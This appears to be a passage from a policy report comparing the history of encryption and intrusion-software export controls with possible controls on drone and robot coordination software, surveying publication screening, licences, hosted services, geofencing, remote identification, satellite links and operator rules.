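When a browser connects to a secure website, it sends a list of the encryption methods it can use. An attacker positioned between the two could change the list to ask for export-grade encryption. The server would then reply with a 512-bit key. Keys of this type must be much longer than DES keys to be secure, and even 512 bits was too short. A bug made many browsers accept the key although they had never asked for export-grade encryption. The attacker could then work out the secret half of the key and read or alter the traffic. Adrian (2016), in *A Retrospective on the Use of Export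 Cryptography*, puts the cost at about $100 in rented computing. Servers often kept one export key until they restarted, so a single payment could expose many visitors. Researchers demonstrated the attack on the NSA's website, according to Virus Bulletin's *FREAK attack takes HTTPS connections back to 1990s security* (2015), although it gave them no access to the agency's network.

Durumeric, Adrian and colleagues (2015) scanned the internet daily to see which servers still accepted the weak keys:

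| Secure web servers | 3 March 2015 | 10 March 2015 |
|---|---|---|
| With certificates that browsers trust | 36.7% | 6.5% |
| All | 26.3% | 11.8% |
| At the million most popular domains | 9.6% | 8.5% |

Popular sites started from a lower level but improved little in the first week. The sites still on the list on 10 March included those of MIT, the US Senate and the federal government's jobs service. A year later the share among trusted servers had fallen to 1.8 percent.

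Logjam, announced in May 2015, used the same kind of downgrade against Diffie-Hellman key exchange, another way of agreeing on keys. *Imperfect Forward Secrecy* (Adrian, Bhargavan and colleagues, 2019) found that 8.4 percent of secure sites among the top million and 3.4 percent of all servers with trusted certificates were vulnerable. Most of these shared one of two 512-bit prime numbers. After a week of computing for each prime, the researchers could break an individual connection in about 70 seconds. A third attack, DROWN, followed in 2016. It exploited a 1995 protocol whose export mode kept only 40 bits of each key secret and sent the rest unencrypted.

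These percentages measure exposure, and nobody has counted how many people lost data this way. An attacker also needed a position on the victim's connection and, for FREAK, a victim with a vulnerable browser. Careless programming contributed too, but without export-grade options attackers would have had nothing to downgrade connections to. Adrian notes that engineers were drafting the relevant protocol while Bernstein's case was in the courts. Negotiators had chosen the limit so that the NSA could read foreign traffic, and it later allowed an attacker with $100 to read American traffic.

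### What survives

American law still requires a licence to export controlled encryption to any country except Canada, but most products qualify for License Exception ENC if their exporters meet its conditions. *Encryption items*, the current regulation from the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), states that encryption software is controlled because of what it can do, not because of the ideas it contains. That wording dates from the litigation of the 1990s.

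More sensitive products face stricter conditions. Mass-market software is largely exempt, and in 2021 the Commerce Department stopped requiring annual self-classification reports for most of it, according to Goodwin (2021), a law firm's summary. Some other products still need such a report under BIS's *Supplement No. 8 to Part 742*. Companies send it to both the department and a coordinator at Fort Meade, where the NSA has its headquarters. According to BIS's *License Exception ENC*, network infrastructure, unpublished source code and products customised for governments need an official classification first and sales reports every six months. The government has thus largely given up the first purpose that the National Research Council identified but kept the second, monitoring the market.

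Publicly available encryption source code is outside the department's rules, even if its owner charges companies a fee to build commercial products from it. Developers used to have to e-mail the government whenever they published such code, but since 2021 they have had to do so only for "non-standard" cryptography. The Linux Foundation's *Non-Standard Cryptography* explains that the term covers proprietary or unpublished methods that no recognised standards body has adopted.

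### Intrusion software

In December 2013 the Wassenaar states added an entry prompted by companies such as Hacking Team in Italy and FinFisher in Germany, which sold police and intelligence agencies complete systems for breaking into phones and computers. The states defined "intrusion software" as software that evades a device's monitoring tools or defeats its protections, and that extracts data, changes data, or makes the device run outside instructions. They listed the systems that generate, deliver or operate intrusion software and the technology for developing it, but not the software itself.

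Security researchers objected that the wording of the controls also described their own work. Companies hire testers to break into their networks before criminals do. Someone who discovers a flaw usually writes a short program, called an exploit, to prove that the flaw is real, and sends it to the manufacturer, which may be abroad. Requiring a licence to share the underlying technology could delay the repair.

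In May 2015 the Commerce Department proposed a rule on hacking software that would have required licences for exports to every country except Canada, with a presumption of denial for items that supported previously unknown exploits. The department received more than 260 comments, most of them critical. Large companies pointed out that their security teams worked in several countries and might need licences to talk to one another. The department never put the rule into force, and in 2016 the United States went back to Wassenaar to renegotiate.

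The states agreed to the main changes in December 2017. They exempted technology exchanged to disclose vulnerabilities or respond to attacks. They also narrowed the wording on operating or communicating with intrusion software to "command and control", but kept the controls on tools for generating and delivering it. American rules followed in 2021 and took effect in March 2022, more than eight years after the original agreement. They include an exception for most legitimate security work, with tighter limits on government customers in countries of concern.

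European governments applied the controls earlier, with mixed results. Italy gave Hacking Team a general licence in 2015 and withdrew it the next year, after leaked company e-mails exposed its customers. In 2023 German prosecutors charged four former managers of FinFisher, by then insolvent, with selling surveillance software to Turkey without a licence. The EU's 2021 regulation added a catch-all control on unlisted surveillance products that might be used for internal repression. A licensing system does little against abuse if the government that runs it favours the sale. Israel also licenses spyware exports, and its defence ministry approved foreign sales of Pegasus, made by the Israeli company NSO Group.

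### Naming companies instead of code

From 2021 the United States also acted against particular sellers. In November 2021 the Commerce Department put NSO and another Israeli company, Candiru, on its Entity List, so suppliers need a licence to send them American goods or software. It added the spyware group Intellexa in 2023, and the Treasury imposed financial sanctions on Intellexa's founder, Tal Dilian, in 2024. A 2023 executive order barred federal agencies from using commercial spyware that threatened national security or had been misused abroad.

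These measures did not require a definition of intrusion software, and they posed no risk to a researcher reporting a flaw to Apple. They also affected companies' banks, investors and prospective American customers, who care about a sanctions list even if a foreign police force does not. However, the measures came late, because investigators first had to find the spyware on victims' phones and trace it to a company. The company could then reorganise under other names.

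The results up to 2026 are mixed. NSO lost business and money but survived, and American investors bought control of it in 2025. In May 2025, a jury awarded WhatsApp about $168 million because NSO's customers had targeted its users. The judge later cut the punitive damages to about $4 million but permanently barred NSO from targeting WhatsApp, which may hurt the company more. Google reported in December 2025 that Intellexa was still exploiting new flaws in phones despite the sanctions. That same month, the Treasury lifted sanctions on three people linked to the group. In February 2026, an Athens court convicted four people, including Dilian, over the use of Intellexa's Predator spyware in Greece. Naming companies has made the business costlier and less respectable, but there is no reliable data on whether fewer people are being spied on.

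### How far the comparison with coordination software holds

People who doubt that governments can control coordination software often cite encryption as proof, but some of the premises behind that comparison hold better than others.

Coordination software most resembles encryption software in how easily it can be copied. The National Research Council warned that one encryption product taken abroad could be used to make an unlimited number of copies, and a leaked coordination program could be copied the same way. But a copied fleet manager still has to be integrated with the robots it will control, whereas the encryption program PGP worked on any computer as soon as someone installed it.

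Coordination methods such as conflict-based search and the consensus-based bundle algorithm are as public as DES was, and a licence requirement could not make them secret again. Most strong encryption eventually became available as free, high-quality programs, but finished coordination systems such as Northrop Grumman's RISE and Swarmer's software remain closed. Controls on such systems would resemble the surviving rules on unpublished source code more than the failed rules on PGP.

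Coordination software is harder to control than encryption was because it has more suppliers. American controls slowed the spread of encryption because American companies dominated the market and the rest of the world used their default settings. No country dominates coordination software in the same way. Researchers in Hungary and China have flown some of the best-known outdoor swarms, Singapore paid for Open-RMF, German industry wrote VDA 5050, and Swarmer gained its combat experience in Ukraine.

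Encryption controls and controls on swarming software also target different people. Encryption controls kept protection from the large majority who would not go out of their way to get it, which helped an agency that listens to everyone. A control on swarming software has to stop a small number of armies and armed groups that want it badly. Critics of encryption policy concede only that it delayed the use of encryption by making it inconvenient to get, and a similar delay would therefore count for less with swarming software.

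Dependence on hardware and support may make coordination software easier to control. Even for encryption, the National Research Council found that large organisations avoided free programs without a reputable vendor behind them. Coordination software, like machine tools, depends on its vendors even more, so a government can withhold hardware and support as well as the software itself.

Harm to defenders depends on how a rule is written. Weak encryption hurt everyone who relied on it, including the government that required it. A cap on the number of vehicles in an export version, like the ten-aircraft limit in China's rule on radio equipment, would inconvenience a large survey company but would not make its drones less safe. Removing collision avoidance or real-time adaptation to stay outside the American swarming entry would make them less safe. A vendor nervous about the law might well remove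 protective features, as the distributors of Kerberos did, and the people under the drones would bear the risk. The weaker version could also stay in use for many years, since owners seldom replace the software of a working fleet. As in the intrusion-software dispute, a rule that describes techniques may also restrict code that engineers need to test a fleet for faults or an airport's defences against drones.

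Under the reasoning in *Bernstein* and *Junger*, free-expression law would probably protect an American who publishes a planner's source code. This protection is less secure than campaigners sometimes suggest, because the *Bernstein* opinion was withdrawn and *Junger* left the national security argument undecided. Neither case dealt with the trained weights of a neural network, which no person can read as an explanation of anything. The cases also don't give a company the right to ship a configured controller to a foreign army or send engineers to install it.

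## Controls on code, services, devices and operators

An export licence is only one of the control points between a research paper and a working fleet. Journal editors, companies that host software, installers, drone makers, network operators and aviation regulators are responsible for most of the others, though they may never read an export control list. Each deals with the user at a different time, and some can still act long after the software has crossed a border.

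### Research before publication

Robotics researchers can make the earliest check for misuse risks, but they are not required to. bioRxiv and medRxiv, where biologists and medical researchers post papers before formal review, screen submissions for health and security risks. Righetti and Boulanin find nothing comparable in robotics and propose four remedies. Universities would teach the risks of misuse within regular robotics courses, for instance as students design a particular system. Funders, journals and conferences would require or reward risk assessments. The field would screen high-risk papers and restrict access to high-risk code. It would also agree on red lines, which are uses its members should refuse to support.

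Most of this depends on someone rating the risk. In Righetti and Boulanin's sample method, a researcher scores the likelihood of misuse and the severity of the harm from 1 to 3 and multiplies the two. A paper on a new auction rule might get 1 for likelihood, because a user would still have to write and test everything, and 2 for severity, for a total of 2, which is low risk. A documented package that coordinates a mixed group of drones might get 2 for likelihood and 3 for severity, for a total of 6. The grid labels 6 as high risk, but the key beneath it puts 6 in both the medium band, which calls for some precautions, and the high band, which calls for drastic ones. Much coordination software would probably score near the boundary between these bands, so its rating would depend on who scored it.

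Screening would be most effective against a group that wants a finished package and cannot build one. It would be less effective against a foreign military whose own engineers can work from published papers. Righetti and Boulanin also see a danger to science, because a laboratory, company or government could use screening as an excuse to keep its research closed. They want clear rules to prevent this.

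One proposal is for users of risky code to identify themselves through a trusted source and state their purpose, as customers of gene-synthesis companies already do. The comparison is imperfect because a gene-synthesis company makes each order separately and can check each one, whereas a repository cannot recover a copy once a dishonest user has downloaded it. Code that only approved users can download may also no longer count as published, so a laboratory that restricts access could need an export licence to share its code with a foreign colleague, while one that releases it openly would not.

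Staged release means putting out a project in parts and watching for misuse before releasing the next part. Righetti and Boulanin cite OpenAI's language models from GPT-2 to GPT-4 as an example. A company can watch how people use a model on its own servers, but a university that posts a planner learns little about what happens on other people's robots. Staging would therefore gain time but produce little of the information that is supposed to justify the wait.

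The case for openness is strong, and Righetti and Boulanin largely accept it. Open publications and code let researchers reproduce results, build on one another's work and enter the field cheaply. Other researchers improved LaCAM, for example, by starting from its author's code. Righetti and Boulanin call indiscriminate closure "a very damaging response". But openness also carries security risks. They report that unknown actors tried to plant a backdoor in XZ Utils, a compression program distributed with Linux, and that most users of ROS admit to spending too little on cybersecurity.

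Restricting a textbook auction rule would hurt students and small companies and prevent very little misuse. The case is stronger for withholding a tested package that would save its user months of integration, although small survey companies would miss it most. Longo argues that developers should build limits on a system's purpose into it from the start, because data, algorithms and categories move between civilian and military projects. That is easier in a new system than in a library that thousands of people have already copied.

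### Licences and pledges

A researcher can also publish code under a licence that forbids certain uses. Righetti and Boulanin suggest that such terms would give the owner grounds to revoke access, refuse updates, sue or blacklist a user. The user accepts the terms at download, but nobody checks compliance unless a breach comes to light. A warehouse company with a legal department would probably comply, but a criminal group would not, and the owner would find it hard to sue a foreign army. Righetti and Boulanin concede that self-imposed rules may lack a robust legal basis, but they see an advantage in rules that can apply across national borders.

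These licences also hinder civilian work. The Open Source Initiative's widely used definition of open source excludes licences that forbid particular fields of use, so many projects could not adopt the code. A ban on all military use would exclude STEADFAST, whose drone research serves firefighters as well as soldiers. Owners also cannot easily restrict code they have already released under a permissive licence. The Apache 2.0 licence, which covers the Open-RMF example code, grants copyright permission irrevocably.

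The robot makers' 2022 pledge not to weaponise general-purpose robots applies at the point of sale. The signatories also called for regulation, so they evidently did not think a promise was enough. Righetti and Boulanin describe efforts of this kind as very narrow. The pledge covers only weapons, so an army can still use the same robots to carry supplies or inspect a building. It also binds only six organisations, so a buyer can go to another manufacturer.

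Boston Dynamics already applies some of the stronger measures that Righetti and Boulanin recommend, such as revoking access. These measures do little harm to civilians, since few of them want to arm a robot.

### Hosted fleet services

A fleet manager can run on its vendor's servers, with the robots connecting over the internet. The vendor can then check the customer before opening an account, see how many robots are connected and what jobs they do, keep logs, and suspend the service if the customer is not who it claimed to be. An exporter of software that customers run themselves has to make most of these judgements before delivery.

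Suspending a coordination service would disrupt a warehouse company most, because its robots would stop within minutes. It could also hinder a criminal group that wanted a coordinated fleet without hiring programmers. Most foreign militaries would insist on running their own service, because it would be foolish to depend on one that a company in another country could switch off.

A vendor's power to monitor and suspend a hosted service makes hosting unattractive to many lawful customers. A mistaken suspension could halt deliveries in a hospital, and a competitor or hacker who obtained the logs could learn how a business works. A broken internet connection could also stop every robot on the floor. Customers therefore have good reasons to ask for software that runs on site. Once the vendor agrees, it can no longer see most of what the customer does, but it keeps whatever influence updates and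 licence keys provide.

Logs could later show whether a group of drones was exchanging data, even if nobody read them in time to prevent harm. But Longo warns that requirements for logs and formal authorisations can demonstrate control on paper without helping anyone exercise judgement. For example, a vendor could keep a year of records and never look at an unusual account.

The United States may soon regulate one kind of hosted coordination. Part 108, a rule proposed by the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), would govern drones that fly beyond the operator's sight. According to the FAA's *BVLOS Fact Sheet*, companies called automated data service providers could keep these drones apart from one another and from crewed aircraft. The FAA would approve and regulate the providers, which would have to keep test data and records of software revisions. An operator could also act as its own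 provider. The proposal is meant to keep flights safe, not to keep the software from anyone abroad. But it would have a government agency approve working coordination services, and none of the export rules on software do that.

### Staff, updates and training

Integrating the robots with the software takes work, which gives companies another chance to refuse. *A New Air Traffic Control*, by Audronis and Abramovitz, describes how much work this can be. Their company, Tempest Droneworx, set out to let one pilot control several ordinary drones of different makes without modifying the drones. The job looked straightforward because nearly all the drones used the MAVLink protocol.

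Audronis and Abramovitz conclude that "MAVLink compatible" has become little more than a buzzword. Drones with PX4 autopilots could wait between instructions, but those with ArduPilot dropped the connection unless commands kept coming. In a mapping flight with two drones, the PX4 aircraft at first accepted each new waypoint in under a quarter of a second, but took nearly 25 seconds by about the sixteenth phase. One manufacturer had given all its controllers the same network address, so the software could not tell them apart. Even two drones of the same model could behave differently because their firmware differed.

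They have an interest in saying so, because they sell software that deals with these problems. But Northrop Grumman's engineers, with a far larger fleet, had similar trouble with supposedly identical vehicles. Nearly every manufacturer Tempest approached went out of its way to help, and one company's chief technology officer helped to solve the address problem. This matters for export control because a buyer whom those manufacturers turned away would have had to find the answers alone.

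A company can check a customer when it signs a support contract, and again whenever it sends an engineer, trains a crew or releases an update. Refusing support would slow a criminal group or an army that had the code but not the experience, though it would rarely stop a determined army for good. The burden on civilians is modest because the company already needs to know who the customer is and where the robots are.

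However, the knowledge spreads as engineers change jobs, and *A New Air Traffic Control* itself saves the next team some of the searching. Withholding updates, unlike withholding advice, may also leave robots working with known faults, which puts anyone near them at risk. When DMG MORI leaves a relocated machine tool switched off, it does not create this danger.

### DJI's retreat from geofencing

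Geofencing is a control built into the drone's software, which compares the drone's satellite position with a map and can stop it from flying in a restricted area. DJI introduced it in 2013, when there were few formal rules, to keep its customers from straying near places such as airports and prisons. It was always voluntary, and DJI has called it a tool for education rather than enforcement.

DJI (2025) announced that from 13 January 2025 its American apps would show official FAA data in place of its own maps, and that former no-fly zones would become warning zones. Pilots can dismiss the warning and carry on, according to PetaPixel's *DJI Gets Rid of No-Fly Zones, Users Expected to Fly Safely* (2025). DJI had made the same change in Britain and several EU countries a year earlier. It argued that operators have final responsibility, that public knowledge of the rules had improved, and that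 remote identification had made enforcement easier.

There was also a more practical reason. Lawful pilots often need to fly in restricted areas, so DJI had to unlock those areas on request. It handled more than a million requests in a year, according to The Watch's *Drones pose increasing risk to airliners near major U.S. airports*. A DJI official said that no other manufacturer had geofencing switched on and that no government rule required it. DJI was therefore paying for a safeguard that its competitors did not use. The FAA confirmed to reporters that it does not require geofencing.

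Nobody has shown how the removal of geofencing affected safety. ASSURE, a group of universities, wrote in a study for the FAA that the removal raises concerns about flights into protected airspace. The best-known accident happened just before the removal, in January 2025, when a small DJI drone damaged the wing of an aircraft fighting the Los Angeles wildfires. The pilot's lawyers argued that geofencing should have stopped the drone but had failed, according to DroneXL (2026). He paid $65,169 in restitution.

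Reports of drones near American airports don't settle the question either. *FAA Data Shows Drone Sightings Near Airports Nearly Doubled in Second Quarter* (Magill, 2026) gives 601 reports for April to June 2026, up from 320 in the previous quarter. But there were 617 in the same months of 2025, so the rise looks seasonal. Reports fell from 382 in the last quarter of 2019, when geofencing was in force, to 304 in the last quarter of 2025. This doesn't show that airports became safer without geofencing, because the number of drones and the rules both changed in those six years, and many reports are probably mistaken. For example, after an airliner's crew reported a drone at Newark in June 2026, the FAA found no evidence of one.

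Geofencing restricts where drones fly, not how they work together, so it applies equally to one drone or fifty. It mainly stops people who would obey a rule if they knew about it. A drone-show company has to ask permission to fly at many of its venues, while warehouse robots on the ground are unaffected. A foreign military can build drones without the feature.

DJI's decision mattered because of the company's size. It had about 70 percent of the drone market, according to ASIS International's *DJI Ban Ramifications in United States*. In December 2025 the Federal Communications Commission barred new foreign-made drones from the American market on security grounds. If buyers there turn to many smaller makers, no single company will be able to change the behaviour of most drones with an update. A government that wanted geofencing back would then have to require it by law and find someone to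 answer the requests.

### Remote identification

Remote identification applies once a drone is in the air, when it broadcasts an identity and a position that police and others nearby can receive. In December 2024, Boston police arrested two men after a drone flew dangerously close to the airport, and The Watch reports that the signal helped officers find them. A warehouse company does not need remote identification indoors, and a drone-show company can comply at little cost.

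Identification helps only when the drone transmits, someone is receiving the signal and an officer can get there in time. The drone in the wildfire collision may not have been broadcasting, and the FBI said it would have to find the pilot by other means, according to Engadget's *DJI will no longer block US users from flying drones* (2025). ASSURE found that most flights are short, which limits the chance to intervene, and recommended making the system more effective.

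A standard broadcast includes the position of the control station, so investigators could treat a dozen drones reporting the same position as a sign of central control. It would not be proof, since several pilots can stand in one field. Criminals and armies have strong reasons not to broadcast, and a missing signal is at most a reason for suspicion.

### Positioning, radios and Starlink

Most outdoor fleets depend on satellite positioning, but it is a poor control point. Receivers do not transmit, so the satellites' operators do not know who is using the open signals and cannot cut off one user. Jamming the signals in an area also affects ambulances, ships and farm machinery. Companies that sell correction signals know who their customers are and can close an account, but a fleet that loses the service can often keep operating with wider spacing between robots.

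Radio makers can check buyers at the time of sale, but afterward a mesh network can run without the manufacturer's help unless its radios require a subscription or an update. Many radios that suit a drone group also suit a mine or a port, so a strict rule would burden many ordinary buyers.

Satellite internet gives its supplier much more control, because every terminal has to log in to the company's network. Russian forces had been using SpaceX's Starlink service at the front and on some attack drones. Early in 2026, Ukraine and SpaceX began to register terminals in Ukraine, and SpaceX then cut off those that were not on the approved list. Ukrainian officials soon reported serious disruption to Russian communications, and the Institute for the Study of War, a Washington research group, judged that Ukrainian forces probably took advantage of it in their February counterattacks.

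The episode suggests that a remote cut-off can hurt even a large army, at least until it finds other links. But most of the evidence comes from Ukraine's side, and Russia restricted the messaging service Telegram in the same month, so it is hard to say how much of the disruption came from losing Starlink. Ukrainians who did not register their terminals also stood to lose service. The cut-off required the cooperation of a private company, which might not be available in another war.

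A satellite terminal carries orders and video between drones and people far away, but it does not coordinate the drones. Losing it would cripple a fleet that takes every instruction from a distant planner, but a local group that exchanges messages by short-range radio could continue with its last task.

### One pilot, several drones

The last check applies to the operator. The current US rule for small drones, published on eCFR, prohibits anyone from acting as pilot or visual observer for more than one drone at a time. According to FAA guidance quoted by Rupprecht Law, automation does not allow one person to operate several drones. The rescue service with ten drones over a flooded town would therefore need ten pilots or a waiver.

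The FAA grants waivers, and one certificate (FAA, 2026) lifts both the limit of one drone per pilot and the rule that the pilot must keep the drone in sight. The operator has to attach the application to it and show the certificate to an inspector on request. Officials review a particular plan before the flight, but they have to spend time on each applicant.

This caution considerably limits what civilians can do with drones. A US customs officer told Audronis and Abramovitz that needing a pilot for every drone left drones "minimally effective" for gathering information. CSIS's *Beyond Line of Sight* describes disaster responders who could not make some of their most useful flights, such as surveys of long stretches of flooded road, because they had to keep each drone in view.

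Part 108 would loosen these limits and replace them with checks on the organisation. DLA Piper's *FAA proposes comprehensive UAS BVLOS regulatory framework* (2025) lists how many drones an operator could have active under an ordinary permit:

| Use | Maximum active drones under a permit | Above that number |
|---|---|---|
| Package delivery | 100 | Operating certificate |
| Demonstrations | 50 | Not available |
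| Aerial surveying | 25 | Operating certificate |
| Civic interest, under a government contract | 25 | Operating certificate |
| Agriculture | 10 | Operating certificate |
| Recreation | 1 | Not available |

The flood survey would fit within the permit for civic work. The permit limits apply to the fleet and do not set how many drones one person may supervise. The FAA says it would judge proposals to fly several at once case by case. Operators would keep a record of each flight, including its path and purpose. The Transportation Security Administration would vet supervisors and flight coordinators, in some cases with a fingerprint-based criminal records check. Operators seeking a certificate would also need a safety management system and a training programme.

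The proposal appeared in August 2025. The deadline set by an executive order, 2 April 2026, passed without a final rule. *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule* (Ryan, 2026) reports that the rule was still under White House review on 3 December, four days before a deadline set by Congress. Much of the argument is about which aircraft must give way to drones, which has little to do with coordination. The final numbers may differ from the proposed ones.

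British rules depend more directly on how the drones coordinate. The Civil Aviation Authority (CAA)'s *Unmanned Aircraft Systems Rotary Wing Swarm Operations* (2022) defines swarming as flying more than one drone under collective rather than individual control. This includes a pair of drones, or a light show whose drones never react to one another. Every swarm flight, including tests, needs an authorisation. The guidance deals with multirotor drones that stay in sight, and anyone planning another kind of swarm has to approach the CAA separately.

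The applicant submits a three-volume safety case, which must explain whether the drones follow a leader, form a mesh or fly to preset points, how they avoid one another, and what happens if the control link fails. It must also identify any single fault that could cause the whole system to fail. The swarm may contain no more drones than the job needs. Someone at the site must be able to abort the flight quickly, without commercial pressure. At public displays, the crowd must stay at least 50 metres outside the flying area and its safety margin.

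These questions address the software more directly than anything on the export lists, and a competent show company can answer them. The guidance also calls for 28 days' notice of each flight. A rescue service responding to a flood could not give that notice and would need some other arrangement. For a small research group, the paperwork for a single test may take more work than the test itself.

Neither country's system reaches people who do not apply. The FAA fined drone operators in 2025 and suspended or revoked licences (FAA, 2026), but these penalties come after a violation and matter mainly to people with a licence and a business to lose.

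### Four users at six control points

The table scores each control point from 1 (low) to 3 (high). High concentration and visibility make a control easier to apply, while easy substitution and high civilian cost count against it. The last four columns estimate how much a refusal would hinder each user. The scores are judgements based on the cases above, and another reader might change some of them by a point.

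| Control point | Supplier concentration | Visibility | Ease of substitution | Civilian cost | Warehouse firm | Drone-show company | Criminal group | Foreign military |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published code | 1 | 1 | 3 | 3 | Little | Little | Little | Little |
| Hosted fleet service | 2 | 3 | 2 | 2 | Much | Some | Some | Little |
| Integration and support | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 | Much | Some | Some | Some |
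| Geofencing and remote identification | 3 | 2 | 3 | 2 | None | Much | Some | Little |
| Satellite internet | 3 | 3 | 2 | 2 | Little | Little | Little | Some |
| Operator permission | 3 | 2 | 1 or 3 | 3 | None | Much | Little | None |

Code scores 1 on supplier concentration because researchers in many countries publish planners. Hosted services and integration score 2 because several companies sell them but few have a tested product for mixed fleets. Geofencing and identification score 3 because of DJI's market share. Satellite internet scores 3 because Russian units had come to rely on one company's network. Operator permission also scores 3 because each country has a single aviation authority.

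Visibility is lowest for code, since a download reveals little about its purpose. A hosted service scores 3 because the vendor can see the account, the robots and their jobs. Satellite internet also scores 3 because every terminal logs in. Integration scores 2 because a company knows where it sends its engineers but not where its former employees work. Remote identification shows police only the drones that broadcast, and a regulator knows a lot about applicants but almost nothing about anyone else, so those rows also score 2.

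Code and drones are the easiest to replace, because users can download another planner and buyers can choose another make of drone or build one from parts. Local software can replace a hosted service after some months of work. Outside engineers can also be replaced, though training a team takes time, and an army that loses satellite internet can use less convenient links. The rows for these three score 2. Permission has two scores because a lawful company cannot get it anywhere else, while a criminal flies without it.

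Restricting code would burden civilians most, with a score of 3, because students, laboratories and small companies all build on it. Operator permission also scores 3 because it can require a pilot for every drone. Controls on hosting, geofencing and satellite internet each score 2. Hosting controls risk mistaken suspensions and exposed business data, geofencing led to the million unlock requests, and a register for satellite internet can cut off lawful users. Checks on support score 1 because the contract already names the customer and the site.

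All four entries of "much" belong to lawful companies. A warehouse firm would lose its working day without the hosted service and its production without support. The other controls would affect it less, because it buys a finished product instead of downloading code, has wired internet, and runs ground robots indoors, where aviation rules don't apply. A drone show company depends on permission to fly and on drones that will take off at the venue. Its crew is trained and it can compute the paths in advance, so it could manage for a while without outside engineers or a hosted service. It hardly needs satellite internet, because its drones fly close to the ground station, and it can write its own choreography without public code.

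There is no public record of a criminal group using coordination code, so restricting the code would change little. Such a group would most easily get a coordinated fleet through a ready-made service with someone to set it up, so both of those rows are marked "some". Device limits may hinder groups that fly ordinary commercial drones. Most of their pilots work close enough not to need a satellite link, and they do not ask for permission.

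A foreign military can read the papers, host its own software and build drones without a manufacturer's limits, and no civilian regulator abroad can ground its drones. Losing experienced engineers would mainly delay its work. If it relied on a satellite network and lost access, it would be hampered until it replaced the links.
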